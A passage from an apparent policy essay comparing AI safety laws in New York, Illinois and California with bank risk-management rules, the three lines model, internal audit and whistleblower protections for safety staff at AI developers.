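New York came closer to barring dangerous launches by law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from deploying models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. In March 2026 the governor signed the amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the prohibition and repeats California's governance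 duty almost word for word.

The amended act forbids large developers to deploy a model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must name three contacts, whose only stated job is to receive officials' questions. Under the act, an objection from the company's safety team cannot block a launch. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

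Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds an annual independent audit from 2028. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), auditors must assess a developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel". No other state law comes as close to requiring a check of whether safety staff have real authority.

The effect will depend on how auditors interpret "empowerment". An auditor might read the job description of the executive responsible for safety and find all the right duties, or might ask how often that executive objected to a launch and what happened next. The second approach would produce much of the record that Rosenbacke and colleagues want. But the audit mainly tests whether a company follows its own framework, so a company where nobody can stop the chief executive could still pass.

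The auditor must explain any failure to comply and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). DLA Piper found no explicit right for the state to see the unredacted report.

| Rule | Start | What the company must do internally | Who must be able to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
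| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Commission enforcement of the underlying duties since August 2026 | Assign four responsibilities and resource them | No named person or team; the company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Describe its governance practices and follow them; run an anonymous reporting process | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Describe its governance practices in detail and follow them; name contacts for officials | Nobody |
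| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Describe its governance practices and follow them; have them audited every year; run an anonymous reporting process | Nobody |

Audits of large AI developers may become more common. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organizations that conduct them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

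### What banking rules add

US bank regulators are much more specific about structure. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The guidelines call for a risk management unit and an internal audit unit, each led by an executive one level below the chief executive. Nobody who runs a business line may oversee the risk unit, and the board or its risk committee approves the hiring, removal and pay of the unit's head.

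These guidelines require the risk unit to report serious disagreements, but do not give it a general veto. If its assessment of a risk differs significantly from a business line's, the unit must tell the chief executive and the board. If its assessment differs from the chief executive's, it must tell the board. The published rules of OpenAI, Google and Meta do not require a safety team's disagreements to be reported upwards in this way.

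New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, in force since 2017, requires each firm to appoint a CISO, who must report to the board in writing at least once a year. Amendments in 2023 required the CISO and the firm's most senior executive to sign its annual statement on compliance, so that executive cannot quietly ignore a CISO who refuses to sign. The regulation doesn't specify whom the CISO reports to from day to day. The department that enforces the regulation will also oversee the RAISE Act, so its officials can use the regulation as a model if they write rules on governance.

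There is some evidence that strong risk managers help banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Those with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive had better returns during the crisis.

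These studies address reporting lines more directly than most research on CISOs does, and bank losses are harder to miss than intrusions. But the banks chose their own structures before the 2014 guidelines, and a cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans. The studies therefore don't show that requiring the structure would have the same effect.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how a bank can get around a required structure. Under federal rules, its parent company had to have a chief risk officer, but the post was empty for about eight months in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the collapse, the bank's model showed that year that the bank had exceeded its interest-rate risk limit, and managers changed the model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. An AI developer could similarly rewrite a test that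 its model had failed.

No study seems to have measured whether New York's rule reduced breaches. Better detection would distort such a study, as it does the research on CISOs.

### The three lines model

The bank guidelines follow the three lines model, and the EU Code's division of responsibilities resembles it. In this model, the first line is the teams that run the business and manage the risks it creates. The second line sets risk policy, monitors the first line and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two work and reports to the board.

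Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Researchers and product teams would form the first line, and risk and compliance staff would form the second. He argued that the model could expose risks nobody was managing and give the board a source of information besides management. In a later paper he argued specifically for internal audit.

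Under this scheme, a safety team that both builds safeguards and judges whether they are good enough belongs to two lines. OpenAI's safety organization and Anthropic's temporary group of testers for Mythos Preview both had staff in each role. Moving the testers out of research would put them in the second line.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what the third line, internal audit, would do. Auditors could examine models, the systems around them, or governance, which includes release gates and the controls on overriding them. Checks on governance are cheaper than tests of a model and stay valid for longer, since model tests go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. An auditor could, for example, pick ten launches and ask who approved each one, whether anyone objected and whether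 the approver saw the objection.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine most launches after they happened. More frequent audits would take more of the safety staff's time. Auditors also need sensitive information to do their job well, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists and controls what each can see.

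Schuett warns that audits could slow releases, that few auditors understand the technology, and that independence is hard to preserve in a company run by its founders.

Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards studied how banks had used the three lines of defence model before and after the financial crisis. It concluded in 2013 that the model had blurred responsibility, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Much of the system had become box-ticking, which gave banks false confidence.

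If three lines of defense each miss 20% of serious problems and work independently, only 0.8% get past all of them. But if the second and third lines only check that the first filled in its forms, close to 20% get through. AI developers are at risk of this because auditors who can't run their own tests of a model have to rely on the safety team's report.

The EU Code makes responsibility clearer by assigning the risk to the executives who run research and products, so they can't leave it to the safety team. Signatories still have to write a framework, a report on each model and regular updates, and the few specialists who test models may have to write much of this. The time is well spent if the documents require somebody to give a reason for launching that others can check.

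### Protected disclosure when there is no veto

An employee who cannot stop a launch may still be able to report it outside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes most safety testers. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

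Suppose a tester finds that a safeguard against biological weapons fails, and the chief executive decides to launch anyway. If the company's framework requires that safeguard to work, the tester can report a violation. The chief executive then has to consider that there might be an investigation and that internal emails might come out in court. The right to report gives the tester some bargaining power even if nobody uses it, because managers who expect a report have a reason to fix the safeguard or at least record why they went ahead.

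Under the law, an employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from reporting.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. An employee who files a report gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except those that accuse them personally. This lets a warning reach them even if a manager withholds it, as managers did before the Challenger launch. But directors may not read a report filed three weeks before a release until after the release.

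Whistleblower protection also differs between states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois requires an internal process like California's. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois act creates no private right to sue, whereas employees in California can sue over retaliation themselves. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which may give employees a way to sue.

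Even California's whistleblower protections have large gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to a California Legislature analysis, although developers use outside testers. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so Attaullah Baig's complaints about access to WhatsApp data would probably not qualify. Staff outside safety roles have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

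SB 53's list of people an employee may tell is also short, and it leaves out journalists and independent evaluators. Tomek Korbak said he lost his job at OpenAI for communicating with the evaluator METR. SB 53 might not have protected that communication even if it concerned a catastrophic risk, though other laws might have. The EU Code lists the absence of retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but it too refers to retaliation against people who give information to the authorities.

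A protected report also works best when the company has broken a rule. If the framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety team, the tester has to show that the launch itself is dangerous, which the two sides already dispute. Even if the attorney general sides with the tester, SB 53 provides for a fine but no procedure for delaying the launch.
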